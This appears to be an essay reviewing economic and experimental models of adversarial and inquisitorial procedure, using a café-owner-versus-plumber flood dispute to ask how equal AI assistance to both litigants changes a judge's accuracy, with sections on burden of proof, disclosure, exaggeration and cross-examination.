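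The burden of proof also determines whose AI affects accuracy. If the owner bears it, every ten-point increase in the owner's ability to prove a true case raises accuracy by five points, and better AI for the plumber makes no difference. Only the plumber's ability to prove a true case matters if the burden is on him. Equal assistance therefore helps most when the law puts the burden on the less informed side and the AI can find evidence that side lacked.

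*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) shows why a court may not arrive at the right presumption by itself. In its model, both parties have some basic evidence about an accident, and each may have access to more. The café owner's basic evidence might be that the plumber fitted the valve that afternoon and that a neighbor heard water running at nine. If the judge finds against plumbers who don't answer this evidence, a plumber with a good photograph will show it. Silence then suggests that he has no good photograph, so the judge's presumption is justified.

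But the opposite presumption can also sustain itself. If the judge finds the basic evidence insufficient, no plumber has any reason to answer it. The judge then learns nothing from his silence, so she is justified in finding the evidence insufficient, and owners with only basic evidence stop suing. Demougin and Fluet argue that where the first outcome is better, a legal rule that puts the burden on the defendant can move the court to it. A more active judge can do without the rule by announcing during the case how she will decide if she hears nothing more. They measure success by how strongly the law encourages people to take care, which only partly overlaps with accuracy.

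Shin's model assumes that presenting evidence is free. Emons and Fluet drop this assumption and reach a similar conclusion about equality. Suppose the plumber is liable, both sides know the true loss, and the judge only has to set the damages. The loss is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000, and the judge wants to minimize her average squared error. Documenting the loss costs the plumber $200 and the owner $2,000.

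In this case the model has only one equilibrium. If neither side documents the loss, the judge awards $9,800. The plumber therefore documents any loss below $9,600, since doing so saves him more than the $200 it costs. The owner never has to document anything. Only losses between $9,600 and $10,000 stay hidden, and the judge awards the middle of that range. If AI also cuts the owner's cost to $200, the hidden range may move, but it is still $400 wide. If both sides had faced costs of $1,000, it would have been $2,000 wide. As in the example with proof, the judge's accuracy depends on the side that can produce evidence more easily.

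### When both sides spend more

Unlike the parties in these models, real litigants try to outspend each other. A later laboratory experiment compared how adversarial and inquisitorial procedure affect spending, settlement and the care people take to prevent harm. A potential defendant first decided whether to pay for precautions. If harm followed, the two parties could settle. Otherwise, each spent money on the trial, and the higher spender won, except that the side that deserved to win had a head start. A larger head start represented a more inquisitorial procedure, on the reasoning that a judge who gathers her own evidence gives less weight to what the parties present.

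If the parties are fighting over $100 and the deserving side has a head start worth h dollars, theory predicts that they will spend a total of 100 − h dollars and that the deserving side will win with probability 1/2 + (h/100)²/2. With no head start, they spend the whole $100 and each wins half the time, whatever happened. With a head start of $50, they spend $50 and the deserving side wins 62.5% of the time.

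Suppose AI now doubles what each dollar buys for both sides. Either party can make up the same head start for half the money, so it works like a head start of $25. Total spending rises to $75, and the deserving side's chance of winning falls to 53%. Equal assistance makes the verdict less accurate in this model because it strengthens the parties' efforts but not the judge's own contribution.

Participants in the laboratory spent less and settled fewer disputes under the more inquisitorial rules, and careful defendants won more often. Potential defendants also took more care, though this effect was not always statistically significant. The results on spending and settlement are useful evidence about how people respond to the two sets of incentives. The extra wins for careful defendants are much weaker evidence that inquisitorial procedure finds the truth, because the researchers built that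 advantage into the rules and no judge had to work out who deserved it.

The economist Gordon Tullock compared adversarial litigation to an arms race. Zywicki sets out Tullock's arithmetic in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. Tullock supposed that each party supplies 45% of the resources in an American case and the government 10%, so that 55% of the total goes towards the correct result. If the government instead supplied 90% and each party 5%, as he imagined for inquisitorial courts, the share would be 95%. By the same arithmetic, if tools doubled what each party could do but didn't help the judge, the share would fall to 53% in the American case and 91% in the inquisitorial one. Giving the judge equally powerful tools would restore both shares.

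Tullock admitted that he had no real data showing that European courts are more accurate. His arithmetic also treats the two sides' efforts as the same kind of thing. The hours the plumber's lawyer spends on alternative explanations do not simply cancel the hours the owner spends finding the water-meter readings. Once the judge has seen from the readings that the flow began twenty minutes after the plumber left, the lawyer may no longer be able to use some of those explanations.

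### Whether AI would give the other side a clue

The experiments with Mr. Right and Mr. Wrong suggest that equal assistance would help an adversarial judge most if it turned private information into correlated information. AI could do this without access to the plumber's phone. The owner may not know that tradespeople often photograph a finished job in case of a later complaint. An AI assistant can tell her this and suggest that she ask the plumber whether he took photos. It can also search material she already has and find, say, a line at the bottom of the invoice about job photos being kept on file.

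A clue helps the owner only if she can act on it. Suppose a plumber who is right can prove it 80% of the time, with or without AI, while an owner who is right can prove it on her own only 20% of the time. In half of the remaining cases AI gives her a clue, and three-quarters of those clues lead to the decisive document. Her chance of proving a true case then rises from 20% to 50%. If she bears the burden of proof, the judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. If the judge tosses a coin when neither side offers proof, accuracy rises from 75% to about 83%. If the plumber bears the burden, it stays at 90%.

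In American courts, a party with a clue that a document exists gets it mainly through the discovery rules. Kobayashi and Parker (2000), in *Civil Procedure*, explain that a 1993 amendment to the federal rules required each side to make some disclosures without being asked, and that the party answering a request pays most of the cost, which gives the requesting party a reason to ask for far too much. AI makes a long list of requests almost free to write. It also makes the plumber's four thousand photographs cheaper to search, which weakens his complaint that the request is too burdensome. But his own lawyer would normally run that search, and a vague request gives the lawyer more room to omit the important picture.

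Heavy discovery can also reduce the information available to find because, as Kobayashi and Parker note, it discourages people from creating and keeping records that an opponent might later demand. If plumbers expect an AI to search all their photographs, some will stop taking them. Suppose this lowers the plumber's chance of being able to prove a true case from 0.8 to 0.4. A judge who treats his silence as evidence against him would then be right only 70% of the time, down from 90%. But because plumbers lose without proof under this judge, careful ones have much more reason to keep taking photographs than they would under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the owner.

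Even when both sides know the facts, the judge benefits only if the facts are hard to misrepresent. *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* reports that competition between two experts improved people's decisions in laboratory experiments, although some theories in which experts can say anything without penalty had predicted that it wouldn't. Vaccari (2023) studies two equally informed advisers with opposing interests. The decision-maker can always choose correctly if misreporting is too difficult for them, but otherwise she may receive conflicting advice and choose wrongly. The same AI that leads the owner to ask for the photograph could help the plumber fake a convincing one with the locking nut in place. The judge would then have two conflicting accounts and no reliable photograph, even though both sides had equal assistance.

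Two copies of one AI model know most of the same things, so if researchers give both the same text to debate, neither starts with a private fact. But once the copies can run their own searches or tests, one may learn something the other doesn't know. A copy that gets an unwelcome test result is in the plumber's position, and its opponent can ask for the result only if it has some reason to think the test took place.

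## Models in which each side shows only its best evidence

Few disputes depend on a single photograph. If the café owner and the plumber argue about how much the flood cost her, there may be dozens of repair quotes, invoices and valuations, and each side will show the judge whichever suits it best. AI lets both sides search far more of this material. Whether that helps depends on what the evidence is like and how the judge interprets it.

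### Judging from two extremes

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two ways of estimating something from costly evidence. Under adversarial procedure, each party reports its most favorable piece and the judge works from those two extremes. Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge takes the average of what a neutral inquiry finds. The parties have better information, but the inquiry is neutral, and neither procedure is always more accurate.

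For example, suppose the true loss is the average of all the quotes anyone could obtain. The owner collects n quotes and shows the judge the highest. The plumber collects n quotes of his own and shows the lowest. The judge awards the midpoint. The number n represents search power, which an AI tool increases. Using an AI to produce a thousand valuations under different assumptions and picking the highest has the same effect as collecting a thousand quotes.

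The table gives the judge's typical error (the root mean square) when both sides search equally, measured in standard deviations of the quotes. The second column gives the error of a neutral inquiry that averages all the quotes the two sides would have found between them. The other columns give the error of the midpoint for three kinds of evidence.

| Quotes per side | Average of all quotes | Midpoint, uniform | Midpoint, normal | Midpoint, exponential |
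|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 2.82 |

In a uniform distribution, every value between two fixed limits is equally likely. The truth lies halfway between those limits, and with more search the highest and lowest quotes quickly approach them, so the midpoint of the two quotes improves quickly and beats the average. Klaassen (1995), in *Finite sample optimality of extremes and mid-range*, proves that for a single uniform sample of any size, the midpoint of the extremes is an optimal estimate under a broad class of ways to score errors.

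If the quotes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the two sides' best quotes move further apart as both search more, and the midpoint between them becomes more accurate only slowly. When each side has collected 1,000 quotes, a neutral inquiry that averaged 17 would be more accurate than that midpoint.

With an exponential distribution, which starts at zero and has a long upper tail, the judge becomes less accurate as both sides search equally more. If the mean is 1, the expected midpoint is 1.5 when each side has 10 quotes, 2.6 when each has 100 and 3.7 when each has 1,000. If the true loss were $10,000, the average award would rise from about $15,100 to $37,400. The plumber cannot find a quote below zero, so his extra search barely lowers the midpoint, while the owner's highest quote keeps rising.

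Real evidence probably resembles the uniform case when something limits how wrong it can be. A meter that rounds to the nearest ten liters, for example, is never off by more than five. Careful measurements with many small sources of error are closer to the normal case, as are quotes from competent builders for the same job. Repair bills, lost profits and awards in comparable lawsuits are more like the exponential case, since they can't go below zero but a few are enormous. Disputes about the size of a loss often involve evidence like this, and the exponential case is the one in which equal search most harms a judge who splits the difference.

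### Ten times the search for both sides

Suppose now that the owner starts with 100 quotes and the plumber with 10, and that the quotes are normally distributed. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest quotes as 3.078 standard deviations for 10 quotes and 5.015 for 100. On average, each side's best quote lies half that distance from the true average, so the owner's is 2.51 standard deviations above it and the plumber's is 1.54 below. The midpoint is therefore about 0.48 standard deviations too high on average.

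If both sides get a tool that searches ten times as much, the plumber has 100 quotes and the owner has 1,000. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that puts the highest of the owner's quotes 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The midpoint is still too high by about 0.37 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is $2,000, the owner's advantage falls from about $970 to $730. To halve the original error, both sides would need tools that search about ten thousand times as much. Giving the tenfold tool only to the plumber would remove the error completely, because each side would then have 100 quotes.

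The same tenfold tool works much better on uniformly distributed evidence, where it cuts the average error from 0.14 standard deviations to 0.015. On exponentially distributed evidence, it raises the error from 1.64 to 2.75.

*Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) presents a model in which adversarial procedure leads to better settlements when the parties are evenly matched. Inquisitorial procedure does better once one party has more than a fairly moderate advantage in costs or resources, because the judge has more power to limit the bias in what that party provides. By this reasoning, if both sides get the same AI tool and one keeps its existing advantage, the case for a more active judge still largely holds.

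### A jury that counts facts

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) summarizes an earlier model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which a naive jury, instead of looking at extremes, counts the facts on each side as if they were a random sample. The parties pay for each fact they examine, as if paying to toss a coin, and report only the results that help them. In the numerical examples, the jury still reached the right answer, even when it started out biased.

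Competition between the parties can produce this result. Suppose 25% of the available facts favor the owner, and she gains in proportion to her share of the facts the jury sees. On average, she has to examine four facts to find one that helps her, while the plumber has to examine only one and a third. If examining a fact costs both the same, both do best by examining the same number, so the jury sees the true 25–75 split. Lowering that cost for both doesn't change the split. The law students in the 1973 experiment arrived at 36–64 instead because the weaker side searched harder.

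If examining a fact costs the owner half as much as it costs the plumber, she examines twice as many facts as the plumber does, and the jury sees 40–60. If both sides then get a tool that cuts their costs to a tenth, the jury still sees 40–60.

Cheaper search can still correct some kinds of bias. Suppose the facts are evenly balanced, $10,000 is at stake, and the jury starts out as if it had already seen 20 facts for the plumber. When examining a fact costs $100, the plumber doesn't search. The owner finds about 12 helpful facts and stops, and the jury puts her share at 37%. When it costs $50, she finds 25 and he finds 5, so the jury reaches the correct 50%.

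Other kinds of bias persist however easy it becomes to search for evidence. If the jury gives every fact for the plumber double weight, both sides still search equally hard, and the jury arrives at one-third instead of one-half. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) studied this multiplicative bias and concluded that adversarial presentation of evidence can worsen a jury's initial bias. So it matters whether a biased judge starts with a fixed amount of belief against one side, which that side can outweigh, or discounts everything that side says.

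### A judge who allows for selection

One objection to these examples is that a sensible judge would discount the highest of a thousand quotes, knowing the owner selected it. If the quotes follow an exponential distribution, the highest of 1,000 is on average about 7.5 times the mean, so she can divide it by 7.5. Her award is then right on average, with a typical error of 17%. More search by the owner makes this judge more accurate, since with only 10 quotes she would divide by 2.9 and her typical error would be over 40%.

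To make this correction, the judge needs to know how many valuations the owner collected. If she assumes 10 when the true number is 1,000, her award is 2.6 times too high. She could once make a reasonable guess from the price of a surveyor's visit, but she can't tell from an AI-produced valuation how many others the owner discarded. Requiring each side to report how many valuations it obtained would help if the court could check the answer.

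A judge can infer more from a party's silence if she knows that the party has evidence. In 1986, Milgrom and Roberts studied a decision-maker who relies on interested parties, using an argument that economists call unraveling. Suppose the judge knows that the plumber has a photograph showing the quality of his work on a scale from 1 to 5, with every rating equally likely. He can withhold the photograph but not alter it. If the judge took silence to mean an average job, a 3, a plumber with a 4 or a 5 would show his photograph. The remaining ratings would average 2, so a plumber with a 3 would show his too. The average would then fall to 1.5, so a plumber with a 2 would do the same. Only a plumber with a 1 would stay silent, so the judge can infer that rating from his silence.

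Milgrom and Roberts also found, as Botelho explains, that competition between the parties can make this reasoning unnecessary. If their interests are opposed enough, even a judge who doesn't think about motives can reach the decision that full information would support, because each side wants to show what the other would like to hide. Competition doesn't help with information that only one side has, such as the plumber's photograph, so the judge still has to be skeptical in those cases.

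### How skeptical people are

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people infer bad news from silence. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5. One participant, the sender, saw it and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were more accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were higher. The main sessions had 324 participants and 7,290 pairings.

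Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but they reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11%. The numbers they hid therefore averaged less than about 1.9. Receivers who got no feedback guessed higher, averaging 2.24 when they kept the same role and 2.28 when roles changed. In a version with ten possible numbers, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.62.

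Receivers understood that silence was bad news, but underestimated how bad. Senders predicted this accurately on average, so it made sense for them to withhold a 2. People who played both roles were naive as receivers even though they were shrewd as senders. Receivers also varied widely, and Jin and colleagues estimated that most were close to either fully naive or not naive at all. Whether a litigant gains by hiding evidence therefore depends partly on which judge she gets.

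Feedback reduced the error. When participants learned the secret number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and senders moved towards disclosing everything but the worst number. Showing participants only overall statistics on what senders had reported reduced the error much more slowly. When participants had no feedback and never changed roles, neither the receivers' mistakes nor the senders' withholding fell by a statistically significant amount over the rounds. Real judges are mostly in that last position, because they rarely find out what a silent party was hiding, though some have spent years as lawyers deciding what to withhold. Raising the stakes tenfold in a final task did not eliminate the mistakes.

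The experiment was deliberately simplified so that everyone knew the sender had the information, but a silent litigant may have nothing to show, as in Shin's model. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, model parties who may or may not have evidence and cannot prove that they lack it. When a party is more likely to be informed, a rational judge draws a worse conclusion from its silence, so it discloses more. For example, suppose that any evidence the plumber has is equally likely to put his chance of being right anywhere from 0 to 100%. If he has evidence half the time, he does best by hiding any that puts his chance below 41%. If he has it 90% of the time, he hides only evidence that puts it below 24%.

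AI search can therefore help by making "I couldn't find anything" a less believable excuse, as long as the judge infers more from a side's silence than Jin and colleagues' participants did on average.

Genuine evidence that a party shows can also mislead. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) find that this can happen when a litigant's private knowledge is strong compared with what the evidence indicates at face value. A receipt for a locking nut suggests that the plumber fitted one. If he knows he left it in the van, his decision to show the receipt depends on what he thinks he can get away with, and the judge would have to know his reasoning to interpret the receipt.

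Unraveling also requires that nobody can fake the evidence. If both sides could freely forge photographs, every plumber would show a 5, even one with a 1, and the judge could do no better than guess 3.

### When a second informant makes things worse

Disclosing evidence usually takes money or time, such as an expert's fee or a week of a lawyer's work. Kartik and colleagues show that when it does, adding a second informed party can leave the judge worse off, even if the two parties want opposite outcomes.

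Suppose the owner's evidence shows a 60% chance that she is right. If she doesn't present it, the judge will put that chance at 45%. She would give up 12 percentage points of the judge's belief to avoid having to present it. If no one else testifies, presenting it gains her 15 points, which is more than 12, so she presents it.

If the plumber may also present evidence, the owner expects it to pull a judge who believes 45% somewhat closer to 60% on average, since she thinks 60% is the true chance. Some of his evidence will hurt her, but it will help her if he shows nothing strong. If she expects the judge to end up at 50% without her evidence, presenting it gains her only 10 points. That isn't worth the cost, so she keeps quiet and relies on her opponent. The plumber can reason in the same way. The judge may therefore lose more information from the first party than the second one adds.

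In these models, equal assistance can help or hurt the judge. When only one party has information, the judge benefits if disclosure becomes cheaper or that party becomes more likely to be informed. With two parties, either change can hurt her, because each party may disclose less when it expects more from the other. This problem disappears if disclosure is free, because each party then discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, and the judge benefits from having both. AI that makes disclosure nearly free should therefore be safer than AI that makes it only somewhat cheaper, although expert fees and court time will keep the cost above zero in many cases.

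If hiding evidence costs money and disclosing it does not, the effect reverses and each party discloses more because the other is there. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. If AI helps opponents and auditors find concealed records, it raises the expected cost of hiding them, and equal assistance then helps the judge.

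### Evidence that a party can exaggerate at a cost

Many cases fall between genuine evidence and costless forgery, because a party can stretch the truth if it pays enough. *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a dispute over damages in which both parties know the true amount. The further a party's testimony departs from the truth, the faster its cost rises, as when an expert charges more for a less defensible opinion. Overstating the loss by d costs d²/2.

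If only the owner testifies, she overstates the loss by 1 unit. The judge expects this, subtracts 1 and awards the right amount. The owner can't gain by being honest, because the judge would subtract 1 anyway. If both parties testify, the judge averages their claims. An extra unit of exaggeration then moves the award by only half a unit, so each party exaggerates by half a unit, in opposite directions. Together they spend 0.25 on exaggeration, compared with 0.5 when the owner testifies alone.

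The owner claims $500 too much and the plumber admits to $500 too little. Suppose AI makes any given exaggeration ten times cheaper for both. Each now exaggerates by $5,000. The average of the two claims is still exactly right, but the parties' combined spending on exaggeration rises from $250 to $2,500 because they exaggerate so much more.

The judge stays accurate only if the exaggerations cancel or she knows how to correct for them. Suppose that exaggerating costs the owner half as much as it costs the plumber, and that the judge, unaware of this, simply averages their figures. Before AI, the owner overstates by $1,000 and the plumber understates by $500, so the award is $250 too high. If AI cuts both sides' costs by a factor of ten, the exaggerations grow to $10,000 and $5,000, and the award is $2,500 too high, ten times the earlier error. With normally distributed quotes, by contrast,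 an equal improvement in search reduced the error a little.

In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2009), Emons and Fluet let each party decide whether to testify. Testifying has a fixed cost, in addition to the cost of any exaggeration. The parties never both testify. The owner testifies if the true loss is well above what the judge would have guessed, and the plumber testifies if it is well below. If the loss is close to her guess, both stay silent and she awards her guess. With a fixed cost of $1,000, the award can be wrong by up to $1,000. If AI lowers that cost to $100, the largest error falls to $100. Cheaper exaggeration doesn't affect accuracy in this version, but it still wastes more money.

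Both models assume no limit to how much a party can claim, but in practice a party can't improve on a photograph of a perfectly fitted valve. Kartik and colleagues also study exaggeration with a ceiling, where a party's evidence runs from 0 to 1 and parties with strong cases all make the maximum claim. The judge can't correct for exaggeration among these claims because they look identical.

Lower costs lead more parties to make the strongest possible claim. Suppose the judge starts at 50% and has no other information. Let k be the cost of making the strongest claim for a party with a hopeless case, where k = 1 equals the value of moving the judge from 0 to 100%. If k is above 0.5, that party prefers to admit its case is hopeless. If AI brings k below 0.5, every party makes the strongest claim and the judge learns nothing from it. Independent evidence lowers this threshold. If it would on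 average bring the judge down to 20% in a hopeless case, the strongest claim is worth making there only if k is below 0.2. In the café example, water-meter readings held by the utility company therefore become more valuable as photographs become easier to fake.

### Choosing between two accounts of the same facts

Even when the judge has all the evidence and nobody disputes that it is genuine, lawyers give her two different accounts of what it means. In merger trials, for example, opposing economists present competing models of future prices to a tribunal that couldn't build one itself. Two AI debaters arguing over the same text are in much the same position as those economists.

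*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) treats each side's account as a statistical model of how the evidence arose. The judge tries to choose the account that fits the evidence better, but sometimes makes mistakes. A more ambitious account gains its side more if it wins, but it fits the evidence less well and is less likely to win.

If the judge could always tell which of two accounts was more plausible, both sides would have to offer the most plausible account of the evidence. Whenever the owner exaggerated, the plumber could win with a slightly more plausible account that still favored him. The judge would not need to find the best account herself.

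When the judge makes errors, both sides slant their accounts in their own favor. In Froeb and colleagues' worked example, damages lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence point to 0.2 and 0.5. The best reading of the evidence is 0.349. The plaintiff argues for 0.507 and wins 43% of the time, and the defendant argues for 0.253, so the average award is 0.362. On a scale up to $100,000, the average award favors the plaintiff, whose evidence is weaker, by only about $1,300. But because the judge picks one of the two accounts, each award is either $50,700 or $25,300, which is wrong by at least $9,600.

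The plaintiff departs further from the best reading of the evidence and also argues that the evidence is not very informative, which makes a claim far from that reading seem more plausible. Froeb and colleagues call this an obfuscation strategy. The defendant does the opposite and insists that the evidence is clear.

Constructing an account is free in this model, so better writing tools would change nothing if both sides were already presenting the best account they could. The tools' effect on the judge's ability to compare accounts matters more. If polished writing made all accounts look equally plausible, neither side would have a reason to moderate its claim. In the extreme case, the judge tosses a coin, the plaintiff claims 1, the defendant claims 0, and the average award is 0.5 regardless of the evidence. If the judge used an AI tool to check how well each account fits the facts, both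 sides would have to move their claims closer to 0.349.

More evidence also brings both accounts closer to the truth, but only if it comes from the events in dispute. If AI search adds fifty genuine meter readings, extreme accounts become harder to defend. If each side instead adds fifty fabricated readings, the judge learns nothing more about the flood, and an account that fits those readings well could be further from the truth than one based on the two original facts.

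## A model of cross-examination and reply

When each side shows only its best evidence, the judge has to guess what it left out. In common-law courts, each side can also cross-examine the other's witnesses. After the café owner testifies, the plumber's lawyer may question her in front of the judge and try to show that she is holding something back.

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but soon afterwards conceded that a lawyer can also use it to "make the truth appear like falsehood". Judge Marvin Frankel stressed the second point, and the legal historian John Langbein, a critic of American procedure, dismissed Wigmore's praise as an article of faith. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) quote all three in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, note that there was no theory of how cross-examination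 works, and present a model that provides one.

### How the model works

At first, neither side knows who is right. Each decides how much to spend looking for evidence, and spending more raises its chance of finding some. One piece of evidence is informative but fallible, and there may also be a second, which is conclusive. Each side can then show or withhold what it has found, but it can't forge evidence.

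Suppose the owner, who bears the burden of proof, shows a builder's report that the valve was loose, and the plumber has no evidence to rebut it. She may have shown everything, or she may be hiding a second report that traces the water to the old pipe. The judge thinks it likely enough that she has shown everything, and would find for her. The plumber's lawyer now asks how many people inspected the kitchen, and why she phoned another firm on Tuesday.

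The owner answers truthfully, but in the model even unlimited questioning detects concealment imperfectly. She may sound evasive even if she phoned the other firm only for a repair quote. When questioning makes an honest party look dishonest, the result is a false positive. The lawyer can ask narrow questions, which make few honest owners look dishonest, or broad ones, which expose more concealment but produce more false positives.

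Her own lawyer may then reply by questioning her again, which is called redirect examination. He can ask what the plumber's lawyer avoided asking, such as what she wanted from the other firm.

### Cross-examination without a reply

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the error rate changes. In 100 of 200 floods, the owner is right, and a successful search finds only one favorable report. In the other 100, the owner is wrong, and a successful search finds both a favorable report and a damaging one in 50 cases and only damaging evidence in the other 50. Searches succeed 80% of the time, and the plumber can't find any of the reports.

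So 80 honest owners show a favorable report, and 40 others show one while hiding the damaging report. The judge finds for these 120 and against the other owners. She makes 60 mistakes, an error rate of 30%. Of these mistakes, 40 are against plumbers and 20 are against owners who were right but found nothing.

Now the plumber's lawyer questions the 120 owners. Suppose that when a share α of the honest owners fail, a share β = √α of the concealers fail too. The judge rules against owners who fail only if they are at least as likely to have hidden something as not. The lawyer wants as many owners as possible to fail, so he broadens his questions until this condition only just holds. At that point 80α = 40√α, so α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, and 20 honest owners and 20 concealers fail.

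The questioning therefore corrects 20 wrong verdicts against plumbers and causes 20 wrong verdicts against honest owners, so the judge still makes 60 mistakes. Fluet and Lanzi's first result is that questioning leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, and it doesn't depend on these numbers. With h honest owners and c concealers, the mistakes among those who show a report are αh + (1 − β)c. The lawyer broadens his questions until αh = βc, which leaves c mistakes, as many as before.

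Fluet and Lanzi's conclusions also hold if the lawyer refuses, on ethical grounds, to attack a witness he knows has hidden nothing.

### Why both sides search less

The second result is that decisions get worse once the parties expect cross-examination. In the example, an owner whose search succeeded now wins 50% of the time, down from 75%, so owners have less reason to pay for a search. If the success rate of searches falls in proportion, from 80% to 53%, more owners who are right have no evidence to show, and the error rate rises from 30% to about 37%.

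The side that asks the questions also searches less, because questioning is a substitute for finding evidence. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with a malpractice suit. A patient has suffered harm after treatment, and an old medical record may show a condition that would explain the harm without carelessness. If such a record exists, the doctor's side finds it 70% of the time. The court errs in 20.9% of cases.

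The doctor's lawyer then gets a line of questioning that makes every patient who is hiding a record look dishonest, along with 26% of those who have none. He no longer needs to search for records, so he stops. Until then, his failure to produce a record had suggested that none existed. Now it is not evidence either way, and the court becomes more suspicious of patients. It will act on much cruder questioning, which makes 92% of patients with no record look dishonest, and the error rate rises to 33.4%. If the lawyer kept searching, the error rate would stay at 20.9%.

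### What the reply changes

Of the 40 café owners who fail, some gave damning answers and others gave slightly awkward ones. The plumber's lawyer gains by keeping them mixed, because the group looks just suspicious enough for the judge to rule against them all. One more question from the owner's lawyer can separate the two kinds. The judge then finds for the owners with slightly awkward answers, since most of them are honest.

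In the example, the reply saves 25 of the 40 owners, 15 honest and 10 not. Five honest owners and 10 concealers still fail. The judge makes 55 mistakes, and the error rate on the same evidence falls to 27.5%. The questioning is now only as broad as a neutral questioner would make it, because broadening it further would catch more honest owners than concealers. Fluet and Lanzi show more generally that cross-examination followed by a reply gives the same outcome as questioning by the judge, provided she is equally skilled and can ask the same questions.

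The owner still has less reason to search than she would without questioning. After a successful search, she now wins 66% of the time. If the success rate of searches falls in proportion, to 70%, the error rate is 30.3%, slightly worse than with no questioning. If it falls only half as far, to 75%, the error rate is 28.9%, slightly better than with no questioning. The third result is therefore that the reply reduces errors on given evidence, but the net effect can be either more errors or fewer.

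In Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example, where both sides search, questioning can make the judge more or less accurate. The judge is right 76.8% of the time without questioning, 73.7% with cross-examination alone, and 77.4% when the reply is added. They then try a different set of possible questions, equally good by a standard measure but better at suggesting concealment than at demonstrating candor. With these, the judge is right 71.7% of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with the reply, so she would do best with no questioning.

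### Better questioners on both sides

Suppose AI helps both lawyers prepare sharper questions. In the café example, questions that trip up one in 16 honest owners now catch half the concealers instead of a quarter (β is now the fourth root of α). The table gives the judge's error rate. Where search adjusts, its success rate changes in proportion to the owner's chance of winning after a successful search.

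| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill, same search | 30% | 30% | 27.5% |
| Original skill, search adjusts | 30% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Greater skill, same search | 30% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Greater skill, search adjusts | 30% | 40.6% | 28.2% |

Without a reply, the better tool makes about 32 of the 80 honest owners fail on the same evidence, up from 20. Because the questions catch more concealers, the lawyer can also make more honest owners fail, and the judge will still rule against those who fail. With a reply, the better tool removes ten more mistakes on the same evidence, and the net effect changes from slightly harmful to helpful.

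That change is specific to the example. Fluet and Lanzi did prove that unanswered cross-examination can't reduce errors on given evidence, that it makes decisions worse once search falls, and that a reply reduces errors on given evidence. When they raised both questioners' skill in their 2021 version, accuracy without a reply fell from 72.0% to 71.4% with one set of questions and from 72.1% to 70.2% with another. With a reply, it rose from 74.0% to 74.4% with the first set and stayed at 73.3% with the second. Accuracy with no questioning was 73.7%.

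AI could also make search so easy that the loss of incentive hardly matters. If every search in the café example succeeded, the error rate at the original level of skill would be 25% with no questioning or with cross-examination alone, and 21.9% with a reply.

All of these figures are for two equally skilled questioners. Fluet and Lanzi point out that a reply by a completely ineffective questioner is equivalent to no reply. A café owner without a lawyer could have the same AI tool as the plumber's lawyer and still be that ineffective if she doesn't know what to explain or the court gives her no chance to use the tool before she answers.

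### Where the model may not apply

Nobody in the model can lie outright. The owner can hide a report but can't invent one, and she answers every question truthfully. Admirers of cross-examination value it largely for exposing fabricated stories, and the model can't show how well it does that.

The judge also has to choose one side or the other, which wastes information from the questioning. If she could set damages in proportion to her belief that the owner is right, even one-sided questioning would help on the same evidence. Before the questioning, she gives each of the 120 owners a two-thirds probability of being right. Afterwards, she gives the 40 who failed a probability of one-half and the other 80 a probability of three-quarters. Her average squared error falls from 0.222 to 0.208.

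The most important assumption may be that the judge is fully rational, meaning that she knows how often honest people fail a given line of questioning and allows for it. If she ruled against everyone who sounded evasive, the plumber's lawyer could ask questions that half of the honest owners would fail. At the original level of skill, she would then make about 52 mistakes among the 120 owners, up from 40.

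### Experiments with real witnesses

In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* (Fogliati and Bussey, 2015), 149 children aged about six or nine took part in a staged event. The researchers coached some to report wrongdoing they hadn't seen and others to deny wrongdoing they had seen. A third group saw the wrongdoing and weren't coached. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. Cross-examination then got more of them to tell the truth than repeating the ordinary questions did, as Wigmore would have predicted. But it also led uncoached children to take back true accusations.

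Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, found that the two effects offset each other. They interviewed 56 children, including some whose parents had coached them to describe games they hadn't played. Under cross-examination the liars became more accurate and the truthful children less accurate, so the answers didn't distinguish the two groups. This result roughly fits Frankel's description of cross-examination as "equally lethal for heroes and villains". In Fluet and Lanzi's model, a rational judge would ignore such questioning.

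One reason may be that children don't understand what a lawyer is implying. St. George et al. suggest that a child who misses the point of a subtle question may seem to admit to coaching that never happened.

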